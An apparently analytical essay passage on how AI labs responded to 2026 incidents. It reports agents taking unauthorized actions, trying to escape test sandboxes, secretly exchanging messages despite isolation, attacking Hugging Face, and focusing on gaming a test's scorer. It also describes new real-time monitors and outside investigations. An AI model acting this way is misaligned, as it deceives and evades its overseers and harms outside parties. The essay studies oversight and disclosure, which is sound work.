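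Anthropic also assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some pretraining researchers to safeguards and security, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it finished. Anthropic said that pausing some training environments gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests models.

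OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced new monitoring tools. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to stop the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's blocks actions that look like an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

Most of this is security engineering, which makes an escape less likely to succeed but does little to explain why a model tries to escape. Neither company reported in its account what share of its compute, or how many people, it moved to alignment research. Anthropic also began moving its engineers in April, before the July incidents, so the pause was not solely responsible. The companies may have done more alignment work than they described, but there is too little public evidence to conclude that a few weeks of pausing advanced the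 field.

OpenAI was meanwhile losing experienced safety staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists recent departures including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Achiam, who had led work on mission alignment. Axios does not attribute their departures to the pause. A pause can free time and compute for safety research, but a company benefits less if it loses the people who know how to use them. In the same article, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says that pacing should mean allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay.

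### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. It noticed only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI then let in two outside groups: METR, which tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy. All three published reports in August.

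METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. It concluded that the attackers seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Securing the answers would not help much against such agents, so developers also need to look at how training encourages them to focus on the scorer.

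The investigation was useful beyond OpenAI. Amodei cites METR's report in describing the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", some of which sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic admitted in its assessment of its own cyber incidents that tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. By early September it was also planning an independent review with METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

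Companies that let outsiders in may still limit what those outsiders see. thezvi wrote in December that the embedded evaluators were not getting the full employee-like access companies had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

A classified programme probably would not have allowed an investigation like METR's. Hugging Face could still have detected and reported the attack, but the government would not have had to admit that its AI agents were responsible. It could have brought in investigators with security clearances and given their findings to Congress. It would have been much less likely to publish the number of agents, their methods of communication and their apparent goals, since those details might reveal what the programme was working on.

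Researchers can learn from accidents even when some details stay secret. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually holds a confidential safety investigation and a separate investigation whose report it can release. A slowdown law could similarly require exempt AI projects to admit outside investigators with security clearances and to publish an account of each serious failure, omitting targets and computer code. Researchers elsewhere would then know what kind of fault to look for, but without the model or its messages, they could not test whether their own remedies would have prevented the failure.
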